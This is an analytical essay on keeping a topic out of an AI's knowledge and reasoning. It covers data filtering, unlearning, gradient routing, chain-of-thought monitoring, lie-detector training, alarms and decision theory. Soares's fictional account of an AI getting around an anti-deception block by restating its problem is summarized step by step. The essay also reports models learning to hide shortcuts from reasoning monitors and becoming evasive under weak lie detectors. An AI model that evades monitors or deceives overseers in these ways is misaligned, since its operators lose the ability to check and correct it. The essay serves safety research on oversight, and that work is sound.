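A forbidden subject can also appear in a single sentence of a document about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They withheld medicine, but not biology, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, that fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

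These models could still tell medical words from others almost as well as an ordinary model, apparently because the medical words were the unfamiliar ones. They also learned to decline medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model did, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. An AI with a similar gap might learn to stop whenever it reached the subject of alien minds, but it could hardly follow a finer rule, such as one that lets it estimate the number of alien civilizations but not ask what they want.

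No filter catches everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of its target documents only at a setting where 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. If 50,000 documents in a training set discussed distant superintelligences, a filter of that quality would remove 49,000 of them, along with about 62,000 harmless ones, and leave 1,000. Those 1,000 might not be enough to teach a model a difficult laboratory technique, but it can learn the idea that the world might be a simulation from one clear paragraph.

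Even a filter with a very simple rule lets some excluded text through. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Modern documents with wrong dates and new introductions to old books can get past such a filter, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is no substitute for filtering, because it doesn't reliably remove the model's knowledge of later events (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

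### Removing knowledge after training

Developers use unlearning to try to remove knowledge from a finished model. They collect examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep, then adjust its parameters so that it performs worse on the first set and equally well on the second. This takes far less labeled text than filtering, but by 2024 researchers had found that most of the knowledge remained in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which more than 88% of the knowledge returned after further training. Even training on unrelated material can bring some of it back.

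Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave as if it has forgotten a subject when it hasn't. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they adjusted the bilingual model until its output was almost identical to that of the English-only model, even on Korean text. But when both models were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The researchers also trained a network with random parameters to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

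The same could happen with an epistemic exclusion. Designers might train an AI until it behaved exactly like one with no notion of alien minds, even though it still had everything it needed to model them. No test of its behavior at that point would reveal the difference.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to move the behavior into a partly fresh network. They apply ordinary unlearning, mix noise into the parameters, and train the damaged network to reproduce the output of the undamaged one. Each parameter w becomes

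(1 − α)w + αβN,

where N is random noise, β is its strength and α sets how much of the old value to replace. At the strongest setting they tried, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% of the computing power, and only 0.01% of the training text needed labels.

The effect on other abilities depends on the unlearning method. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One method left the model with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction, while another left it with 6.8% and 62%.

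Newer results are mixed. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood further training on related documents, though a developer who still controls the model can repeat the unlearning with little compute. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a variant that, after retraining, stayed close to a model that had never seen the material, but the retraining used only a tenth of the forgotten text.

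### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Developers can also decide, during training, where in the network a subject goes. For each piece of text, training works out how every parameter should change to improve the prediction. Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), blocks some of those changes depending on what the text is about. In the version by Shilov and colleagues, the steps are:

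1. Developers reserve a small part of the network for the target subject, which in one test was about 3% of each layer.
2. When the network trains on text about that subject, only the reserved part changes.
3. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, developers switch the reserved part off, so the rest learns to manage without it.
4. On text that nobody has labeled, the whole network learns as usual.
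5. After training, developers set the reserved part to zero.

Unlabeled text about the target subject mainly changes the reserved part, so the method tolerates labeling mistakes that would undermine a filter.

Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, which slowed the learning of everything else by 6%. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match one whose knowledge of biology had not been removed.

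| How the model lost biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved part | 92 million tokens |

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Each subject had its own removable module, so a single training run produced 16 possible models. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The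 removal held up well under further training, whereas an unlearned model recovered the knowledge almost completely. When only half of the text had labels, GRAM removed subjects better than filtering did.

In a smaller test, Roland and colleagues used children's stories on 48 topics, including aliens. With a topic's module deleted, the model performed almost identically to one that had never been trained on that topic. But a model without the aliens module can still reason about what a character wants, because the stories about people also require that ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and that the company has not used GRAM in its production models.

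Larger models don't solve this problem. As GRAM models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subject, but only when Roland and colleagues measured the gap in terms of computing power. The larger GRAM models still performed better on the removed subject than the smaller ones.

### Working out what the filter removed

Even a filter that catches every relevant document can leave clues in the others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about a place called "City 50337". The statements gave its distance and direction from well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, but none identified it. The trained model could say that the place was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models learned a coin's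 bias from the results of individual flips, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both, but the inferences were unreliable, especially for weaker models and complex patterns.

In later experiments, models also drew conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one result in which models trained to choose risky options could then report that they were risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they encounter later. If a filter missed a few texts about simulated AIs, an enzyme-designing AI might similarly use them to explain an oddity in its test environment.

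*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to combine several facts without writing down the steps, but only with a lot of training data. A model that writes out its reasoning is less constrained because it can take one step at a time.

### An idea that needs no evidence

These experiments withhold things that a model has to learn from data, such as the Korean word for water. But an AI can arrive by reasoning alone at the idea that another mind may be simulating it. In 1641, three centuries before digital computers, Descartes imagined a powerful deceiver who fabricates everything he perceives. The AI also needs the concepts behind this idea for its ordinary work. An AI that designs enzymes may simulate molecules, knows that programs can be copied, and has to estimate probabilities.

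O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which require no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judges filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. The simulation argument doesn't depend on precise facts, though it isn't a behavior either, so success with virology is weak evidence that filtering would keep the argument out of a model. O'Brien has since written that filtering won't remain effective as models improve, and that a robust solution would also have to stop them from reasoning about the subject using material they are given.

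The talkie model gives some idea of how far a model can go beyond its training text. It was trained on no computer code, but after seeing a few Python programs it could write very simple ones. Given a function that encodes a message, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues want to use such models to test whether an AI can make discoveries that people made after its cutoff date, such as general relativity. The simulation argument would be much easier to discover than general relativity.

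Withholding the relevant texts could still make the thought less common. Suppose an AI that has read nothing about environment coercion must work out all six steps of the attack itself, with an independent 10% chance of taking each one. It would complete the argument on one task in a million, whereas an AI that has read the argument only has to remember it. Over a million tasks, though, the first AI would still have about a 63% chance of completing it at least once. Filtering therefore makes more sense against dangers that allow an occasional lapse than against those where one lapse could be fatal.

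A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post about GRAM asked whether removing knowledge still helps once a model can derive it again. The reply was that it does, because the model might first have to process millions of tokens of virology, which uses computing power and gives the developer a chance to notice. The simulation argument, however, fits in a paragraph, so deriving it takes little computing power and is easy for the developer to miss.

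Withholding data should help more when the harm depends on detail. A faithful model of a particular person requires a lot of information about people, and an AI that lacked this information could not work it out by reasoning. But nobody has any data about real aliens to withhold, and an AI would have to model them from general principles anyway.

The closest experiments concern what AI systems learn about AI. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. O'Brien is studying how much AI safety discussion is in common training sets, and hopes to train models without it to see how their behavior changes. Such experiments could show whether a model that has never read about monitoring or simulated test environments thinks of them anyway.

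### An AI whose abilities are all deliberate

Filtering and unlearning are necessary because a network learns subjects nobody meant to teach it. One of Arbital's designs for a behaviorist AI would avoid this problem by running only on known algorithms. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* adds that such an AI could get its power from a very large computer and work under continuous monitoring. Its designers could keep it from reasoning about distant minds by never building in the ability to model them.

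A modern language model fits only part of this description, because people understand the algorithm that trains it but not everything it learns. A comment on the Arbital page describes a hypothetical system similar to the neural networks of the time, but with internal representations clear enough for people to monitor its thoughts. Gradient routing brings trained networks a little closer to such a system, because it lets developers choose which part of the network learns a subject.

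An AI given only the abilities its designers chose might still go beyond them. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic better, so they built calculators. Similarly, an enzyme-designing AI with no component for modeling civilizations might write a separate program to model them, without changing its own code. Arbital warns that catching most such cases might take constant supervision, and that some could still be missed.

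One commenter saw no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI being used to design better AI. He expected developers to give up the gains from this only if the world became convinced the danger was extreme. Another asked how to classify an AI that starts with one set of features for describing the world and gradually replaces them with better ones it discovers. Such an AI could acquire a concept of alien minds that its designers never gave it, even if it never rewrote its algorithm.

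## Stopping a thought while the system is running

An AI that can form concepts its designers never gave it may start thinking about distant superintelligences in the middle of a task. To enforce the exclusion then, developers have to stop the thought as it happens. They could train the AI to block such thoughts internally, tell it to avoid them, or penalize it when they appear in its reasoning. They could also install an alarm that halts the system and calls a person. The main argument about internal blocks and the relevant experiments all concern other subjects, mainly deception and cheating.

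### A block that the AI works around

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argues against the hope that developers can simply train an AI not to deceive them. He imagines an AI much like the enzyme designer, which is developing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends its experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it a block that recognizes the beginnings of deceptive thoughts and shuts them down. Thinking about how the operators review its work can lead to deceiving them, so the block stops that too. The story then goes as follows:

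1. The AI prepares the longest set of instructions it has ever sent. It checks them with a method that recently worked well, which is to simplify a plan and look for flaws in the simple version.
2. It discovers that longer instructions lead to disproportionately long delays. The operators cause these by reading the instructions and often rejecting them, but the developers have kept the rejected cases out of the AI's memory. Extrapolating from the rest, the AI sees a chance of more than 1% that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.
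3. It investigates and finds that unfamiliar instructions also cause delays, and that the operators may have something to do with it. The block begins to shut down its follow-up questions.
4. A part of the AI that supervises its reasoning sees that the work has stalled and restarts it, but it soon stalls again.
5. The supervising part tries another proven method, which is to restate a problem in abstract form and solve it there. It describes the situation as a network of points and weighted links, a format the AI uses for strategy games. The operators are now points in the network. A search finds a way to send the instructions without the delay, and the block doesn't react because it has never had to recognize deception in this format.
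6. The AI translates the solution back and finds that it had all the necessary knowledge from the start. It begins to investigate why its thoughts fail on certain topics.

The block has already failed by step 5, before the AI knows the block exists, though the AI might go on to remove it deliberately. The AI tries to fix what looks like a fault in its own reasoning, using methods it learned on harmless problems, whereas the AI in Arbital's story about heroin searches for a loophole.

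Soares calls the story fanciful and expects the thoughts of real AIs to be stranger. He claims that any set of methods good enough to design the bacterium could combine to get around the block somehow. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who read a draft, asked why the AI would need anything as elaborate as a network when something more mundane might work. Soares thought this was a fair question. A more mundane way around the block would strengthen his conclusion, though.

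The argument has four premises:

1. Deceiving the operators would serve some goal the AI has in its work.
2. The block recognizes deceptive thoughts only in forms similar to those it met in training.
3. The AI has general methods for restating problems, and a restated problem keeps its solution.
4. Developers cannot train those methods away, or make the block react to every restated problem, without crippling the AI.

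If all four are true, a sufficiently capable AI is always at risk of discovering the benefits of deception without any thought that the block detects. The last premise is the most important for developers. An AI loses little by avoiding obvious thoughts of deception, but it loses much of its intelligence if it can't combine useful methods in new ways. A block that reacted to abstract networks might also make the AI worse at strategy games. According to Soares, early success with a block is weak evidence that it will last, because a young AI has few ways to restate a problem.

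### Whether the argument applies to distant minds

Most of the argument also applies to reasoning about distant superintelligences. An AI could restate "What would a distant superintelligence do?" as a game between two players with known payoffs, and blocking every such game would also stop ordinary work on contracts and bargaining. But the first premise is usually false here, because thinking about distant superintelligences hardly ever helps with a task such as improving an enzyme. Deceiving the operators, by contrast, saves the AI time whenever they are slow to review its work.

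Suppose the AI does a million tasks and has a 1% chance of getting around the block whenever a forbidden thought would help. If deception would help with one task in ten, the AI gets around the block about 1,000 times. If thinking about distant minds would help with one task in 100,000, the expected number is 0.1. An AI with no use for the thought could still have it by accident, but it wouldn't keep running into the block and looking for a way around it.

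There are exceptions. If developers reward the AI for explaining everything it encounters, a ban on reasoning about distant minds leaves a gap in its account of the Fermi paradox, and the AI gains the goal of filling it. The block can also create a goal by itself. If the AI's work on protein chemistry stalls whenever the origin of life comes up, the AI has a reason to find a way to resume the work. A better block would return the AI to the chemistry with an answer such as "unknown", so the task could continue. If the exclusion covers human minds, as it does for a behaviorist AI, Soares's argument applies almost unchanged, because people affect nearly everything in a laboratory.

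If an AI gets around the block by restating a problem as a game between two players, the possible harms also change. Such a game presumably contains nobody who can suffer and no working mind that could escape, so the AI would be more exposed to blackmail and environment coercion than to mindcrime.

### Replies to Soares

Several readers replied that the AI in the story has the wrong kind of safeguard, because its block works like a reflex that the rest of the AI treats as a malfunction. An AI that wanted to be honest, they argued, would use its intelligence to protect its honesty, and would check whether a plan it found in the network might mislead anyone. One commenter compared this AI to a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Somebody suggests describing the business as a network, searching for the best path and hiring contractors to carry out the resulting steps. A colleague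 objects that this is just a way around the rules, and wants to check that none of the steps would require a contractor to break them.

Another commenter doubted that such a check could be both safe and useful. They argued that any thorough search for solutions will sometimes find deceptive ones, and that the AI learns biology by the same kind of search. Forbidding that search would stop the AI's work, but a looser check would allow deception. Others thought giving an AI a lasting desire for honesty was as hard as solving the alignment problem.

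They also disagreed about whether training can teach a concept as vague as deception. Language models have learned to write poetry although nobody can define a poem exactly, which suggests that training can teach vague concepts. The counterargument was that small mistakes matter more with deception. A model with a slightly wrong idea of poetry writes some odd poems, but a capable AI with a slightly wrong idea of deception may act on deceptive plans that it doesn't recognize as deceptive.

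Wanting to comply works less well for an exclusion than for honesty. An honest AI can think freely about deception while checking whether each plan would mislead someone. An AI that wants to avoid modeling distant minds has to check whether a restated problem is really about one, and it may have to do some of the forbidden modeling to find out. The weaker kind of exclusion permits that much modeling, so the AI could recognize that a problem involves a mind it can never reach and stop before working out what that mind wants.

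Soares sees two solutions. The first is to build an AI that would not further its goals by deceiving its operators, which makes the first premise false. Such an AI could consider whether to deceive them and correctly conclude that it should not. The second is to ensure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that reveals the benefits of deception. He thinks this would require a far deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than most proposals assume. For distant superintelligences, giving the AI a narrow task already partly achieves the first solution.

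### Telling an AI not to think of something

Instructions are the easiest kind of enforcement to try. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could follow an instruction not to think about a word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the experiment. The models had to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Lindsey then looked for the unwanted word in their internal activity. He had already found a pattern of activity for each word by comparing the activity it produces with the average for many others. If v is that pattern and a is the model's activity as it writes a token, their similarity is

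a · v / (|a| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The patterns for other unrelated words provided a baseline.

All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most still represented it above baseline when told not to. The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in older, less capable models. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

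In the Claude 3 models, the word was still detectable in the last layer of the network. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by that layer. Someone reading only what Opus 4.1 wrote could not have told that the word had been active.

Some trace of the word is unsurprising because the prompt has to name it, and a trace of "aquariums" is much less than a working model of anything. The experiment also does not test Soares's argument, because the models gained nothing by disobeying. The result does suggest that the concept of distant superintelligences could stay active in an AI told not to think about them, and that its absence from the output would be poor evidence that the instruction had worked.

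### Penalizing what an AI writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can monitor it. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o could detect when o3-mini was cheating, and reading the reasoning was often far more effective than watching only o3-mini's actions and output. When the researchers made a monitor's verdict part of the reward, a little training produced more capable and better-behaved models. But with enough training, the models learned to hide their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

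Google saw a similar effect when it analyzed an existing training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model, and in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

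| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

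Penalizing every mention of aliens would probably reduce the mentions, but developers could not tell whether the AI was thinking about aliens less. But the AI would have less reason to keep thinking about aliens silently than to keep taking shortcuts silently, because shortcuts can raise its score and thoughts about aliens usually don't.

The reward can also be exposed to reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that a technical error did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One commenter argued that the reward would not have depended on the reasoning, because the affected tasks, which included office work and computer use, have checkable results. Another thought the reward could easily have penalized a stated plan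 to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 had much less exposure than Opus 4.7, but this made no significant difference in tests of stealth or of how well monitors could follow its reasoning.

The post estimates that inspecting 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the error. The error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of finding at least one affected episode was about 99.98%. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. A developer who wants to keep a detector out of the reward therefore needs an automatic test as well as occasional inspections.

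### Training with a lie detector

A detector can also read a model's internal activity, so it doesn't have to depend on what the model writes. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, studied what happens when developers use such a detector to help train a model. Their dataset has 65,000 artificial conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. They counted a reply as deceptive if it directly contradicted something earlier in the conversation.

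The researchers first trained the detector on a small number of carefully labeled examples, then used it to sort the rest. Replies it flagged went to an expensive reviewer, who could recognize deception and strongly preferred the truth. The others went to a cheap reviewer, who preferred the deceptive ones, much as a busy customer might prefer a program that falsely claims to have solved the problem. The researchers then trained models on these preferences. The detector influenced the models only by determining which reviewer saw each reply, and was never part of the reward.

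Cundy's *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* reports that training with detectors that caught most lies produced overwhelmingly honest models, while training with detectors that missed many produced models that gave deceptive answers more than 80% of the time. Other training choices also affected the outcome, so no single level of detector accuracy makes the method safe.

A simple calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose a lie gains the model g points if the detector misses it and costs 1 point if the detector catches it. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, the average value of a lie is

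g(1 − t) − t.

When g is 1, lying is worthwhile if the detector catches fewer than half of the lies. When g is 0.01, lying is worthwhile only if the detector catches fewer than about 1%. Thoughts about distant minds are more like the second case, at least during ordinary chemistry, so even a mediocre detector could discourage them.

This advantage depends on having a detector. Cundy's team could label their examples because the conversations contained the truth. Nobody has a collection of an AI's thoughts labeled by whether they concern distant superintelligences, and a detector trained only on obvious examples might miss the restated thoughts in Soares's argument. The models would then learn to avoid the obvious thoughts, and the detector would stop flagging anything, even if the restated ones remained.

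### What an alarm can do that a penalty cannot

When an alarm detects an excluded thought, it stops the AI and calls a person, and developers keep its signal out of training. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train on the final output and never on the methods or signals used to detect misbehavior, because training on them teaches the AI to defeat them. If developers follow this rule, training gives the AI no direct incentive to hide a thought from the alarm. If the alarm then does not go off, that is better evidence that the thought is absent than a clean record of reasoning would be if training had penalized the AI for showing the thought there.

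The rule is difficult to follow perfectly, because developers react to alarms. Suppose they train eight versions of the enzyme designer and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms. They have used the alarm to select a model, and may have picked the one best at avoiding detection. Choosing one of eight is at most three bits of selection, far less than a penalty applied in millions of training episodes. But developers who repeat the process after every alarm will gradually lose that advantage.

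Selection can defeat a test even when the things being selected cannot think. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was trying to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The surviving organisms passed the test but reproduced quickly outside it. He solved the problem by monitoring the organisms as they ran and removing any that sped up. This also selected among them, but it used their actual reproduction rate instead of their test results. An alarm on an AI's total computing use has some of the same advantage against a hostile mind running inside the AI, because such a mind needs computing power whatever form the AI's reasoning takes.

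Alarms that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that grasp text better before further training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. An alarm could read internal activity instead. In Lindsey's experiment, such an alarm might have detected the aquarium concept that never appeared in Opus 4.1's output. The alarm would have to distinguish an attempt to model a distant mind from a trace left by the instruction not to model one. Otherwise, the instruction itself would set it off.

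An alarm also goes off only after the thought has begun, which is too late to prevent all mindcrime and perhaps too late to contain a hostile mind. It can still be in time to prevent harm from blackmail or environment coercion, because these do harm only if the AI acts on its conclusion.

Halting the whole system has a clear advantage over blocking individual thoughts when a short delay is tolerable. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of recognizing a forbidden thought each time the AI approaches it in a new way. If the detector only blocks the thought and the AI makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If the first detection halts the AI until a person has dealt with the cause, the chance is 10%, because the AI succeeds only if the detector misses the first attempt.

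An alarm can also be much more sensitive than a block. Blocking every abstract game between two players would make the AI useless for some of its work, but an alarm for such games only gives people more cases to review. If the AI does 2,000 tasks a day and one in a hundred sets off the alarm, that is 20 cases a day. Soares suggests alerting operators whenever an AI finds a new combination of methods that sharply raises its estimate of success. In his story, this alert would have gone off when the network produced a way around the delay. It would be less useful for catching thoughts about distant minds, because such thoughts seldom raise the AI's estimate that an enzyme will work.

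Developers could also have the block alert the operators whenever it stops a thought. In the laboratory story, the block stops many thoughts, and each time the AI notices only an unexplained stall. If the block had alerted the operators, they could have stopped the AI at step 3, when it was still asking about the delays directly, before it restated the problem.

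## Whether the AI would keep the exclusion

An AI that can examine and change itself might remove its alarms and blocks, and an AI that can't might still help build a successor without them. That is why Yudkowsky mentions reflective stability in his definition. To keep an exclusion willingly, the AI would have to prefer not knowing something, and under standard decision theory a rational agent hardly ever has reason to prefer that.

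### What free information is worth

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should act on a probability that uses more evidence, if one that uses less can also be correct relative to its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967. Good proved that a lone agent that maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses, and raises it if there is any chance that the result will change the choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s but didn't publish it. Torsell (2024) shows in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

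Suppose the enzyme designer has to choose between two designs, exactly one of which works. Design A has a 60% chance of being the right one, and a working enzyme is worth 1, so choosing A without a test is worth 0.6 on average. If a free test always identifies the right design, the AI picks that design and the choice is worth 1. If the test is right 80% of the time, the AI still follows it and the choice is worth 0.8. If the test is right only 55% of the time, the AI picks A whatever the result, so the choice is still worth 0.6.

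The proof takes a few lines. Let u(a, h) be the value of act a if hypothesis h is true, and P(h, e) the probability that h is true and the observation gives result e. An agent that doesn't look must choose one act for every possible result, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ_e Σ_h P(h, e) u(a, h) ].

An agent that looks can choose a different act for each result, and expects

Σ_e [ max over a of Σ_h P(h, e) u(a, h) ].

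For any given result, the best act for that result does at least as well as the act chosen without looking. Since this holds for every result, the total for the agent that looks can't be smaller. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can either impose one tax system on the whole country or choose the best one for each state.

The theorem applies to thinking as well as observing, which matters here because the excluded activity is reasoning about minds that nobody can observe. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* shows that the theorem still holds when an agent's beliefs change for reasons it can't describe in advance, as long as the agent trusts the process. Trusting the process roughly means that if the agent learned it would end up 80% confident of something, it would become 80% confident now.

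An AI that trusts its own reasoning has no reason to want an exclusion, and at best it is indifferent. A task AI may lose very little by being excluded from a subject. If there is one chance in 10,000 that a conclusion about aliens would improve the enzyme, and the improvement would be worth 10 units, the AI's expected loss is 0.001 units. Thinking also takes time and computing power, so a task AI might decide that the subject isn't worth pursuing. But it would still have no reason to protect the exclusion, and it might remove it while tidying up its code.

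### Thinking that the AI should not trust

Good's theorem assumes that looking at something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to learn correctly from what it sees. In another of Skyrms's examples, a villain is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. You would do better not to run the experiment, even if it is free.

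An AI could see some of the dangers described on Arbital in the same way. If modeling a hostile superintelligence might let the superintelligence take control of the AI, the modeling could corrupt everything the AI does afterwards. An AI with almost any goal would want to avoid this, because the superintelligence would pursue a different goal.

Whether the AI would keep the exclusion is less clear for environment coercion. An AI that thinks it is a mistake to weight worlds by the number of copies of itself they contain, but expects that long reflection might change its mind, has a reason to avoid that reflection. An AI that already accepts the weighting would regard its new certainty that it is a copy as something it had learned. It would see the exclusion as a barrier to the truth, although its operators would think this AI needed the exclusion most.

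Ahmed and Salow argue that even honest observation can predictably mislead. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you the direction only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, you are left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so your evidence favors an even number when the truth is odd. Likewise, it favors odd whenever the number is even. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays $1, you will buy the losing bet every time you look, so you do better not to look. The example relies on the disputed assumption that you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. If you could, you would know the hand was at 53, because only 53 leaves those three options. A blurred model of a distant mind might mislead an AI too, but nobody has shown that it would do so this reliably.

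### The advantage of not hearing a threat

Knowledge can also leave an agent worse off when others predict how the agent will use it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that Good's guarantee fails when an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states that matter to it, as they can in games against other agents.

Skyrms gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking only a box that may hold $1,000,000 and also taking a second box that holds $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and offers you a free look inside the first box, with no loss of accuracy if you accept. An agent that follows evidential decision theory expects $900,000 if it declines and takes only that box. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it expects only $101,000 and should refuse the free information. But an agent that could be relied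 on to leave the $1,000 whatever it saw would lose nothing by looking.

Schelling (1980) applied similar reasoning to extortion in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home, and a threat to punish a crying child fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. Schelling suggested that a person might evade extortion by moving somewhere conspicuously isolated, or even by breaking the hand they use to sign checks.

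A numerical example shows which AIs benefit from ignorance. Suppose an AI loses 10 units if it surrenders to a distant mind, loses 30 if it is punished, and gains 1 from understanding distant minds because this improves its predictions. The distant mind threatens only AIs it expects to surrender.

| | The AI models distant minds | The AI is known not to model them | Gain from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
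| An AI that would give in | 1 − 10 = −9 | 0 | 9 |
| An AI that would refuse | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An AI that would give in to threats has a good reason to keep the exclusion, because staying ignorant of them protects it when it lacks the resolve to refuse. If it would refuse anyway, it has a small reason to remove the exclusion. Training the AI to resist threats therefore takes away its strategic motive for staying ignorant, which is a problem for designers who want both protections. They might still want the exclusion to prevent mindcrime, but the AI would then have to share that concern.

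Ignorance helps only if the blackmailer knows about it before committing to the threat. Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender is already bound to carry out the threat. If the blackmailer wrongly believes that the threat will get through, it may commit itself and then have to punish a victim who never understood the demand. If q is the probability of this mistake, the ignorant AI in the table expects −30q, which is better than −9 as long as q is below 30%.

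People can make their ignorance visible. Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd can see that no messages are getting through. An AI can't show a distant mind anything, so that mind has to predict whether the AI will stay ignorant. If it predicts that the AI will eventually remove its own exclusion, the exclusion won't deter it.

The AI also seems to face a circular problem, because it has to think about blackmailers to see why it should not think about them. Schelling's example of a witness suggests a way out. Nobody can intimidate a witness into false testimony if he is in custody and can't be told what to say, even if he guesses that somebody would like to hurt him. An AI could likewise understand that some minds might threaten it, without working out what any of them would demand. The weaker kind of exclusion allows this,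 so the AI could have a reason to keep the exclusion without first breaking it.

### Committing before looking

The forum post *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”* illustrates useful ignorance with two people who parachute into unfamiliar mountains and have to find each other. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive. He announces where he is and sits down, and the other has to spend two days walking to him. A commenter notes that if both people know the trick, they are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If both break their radios, neither hears where the other is waiting.

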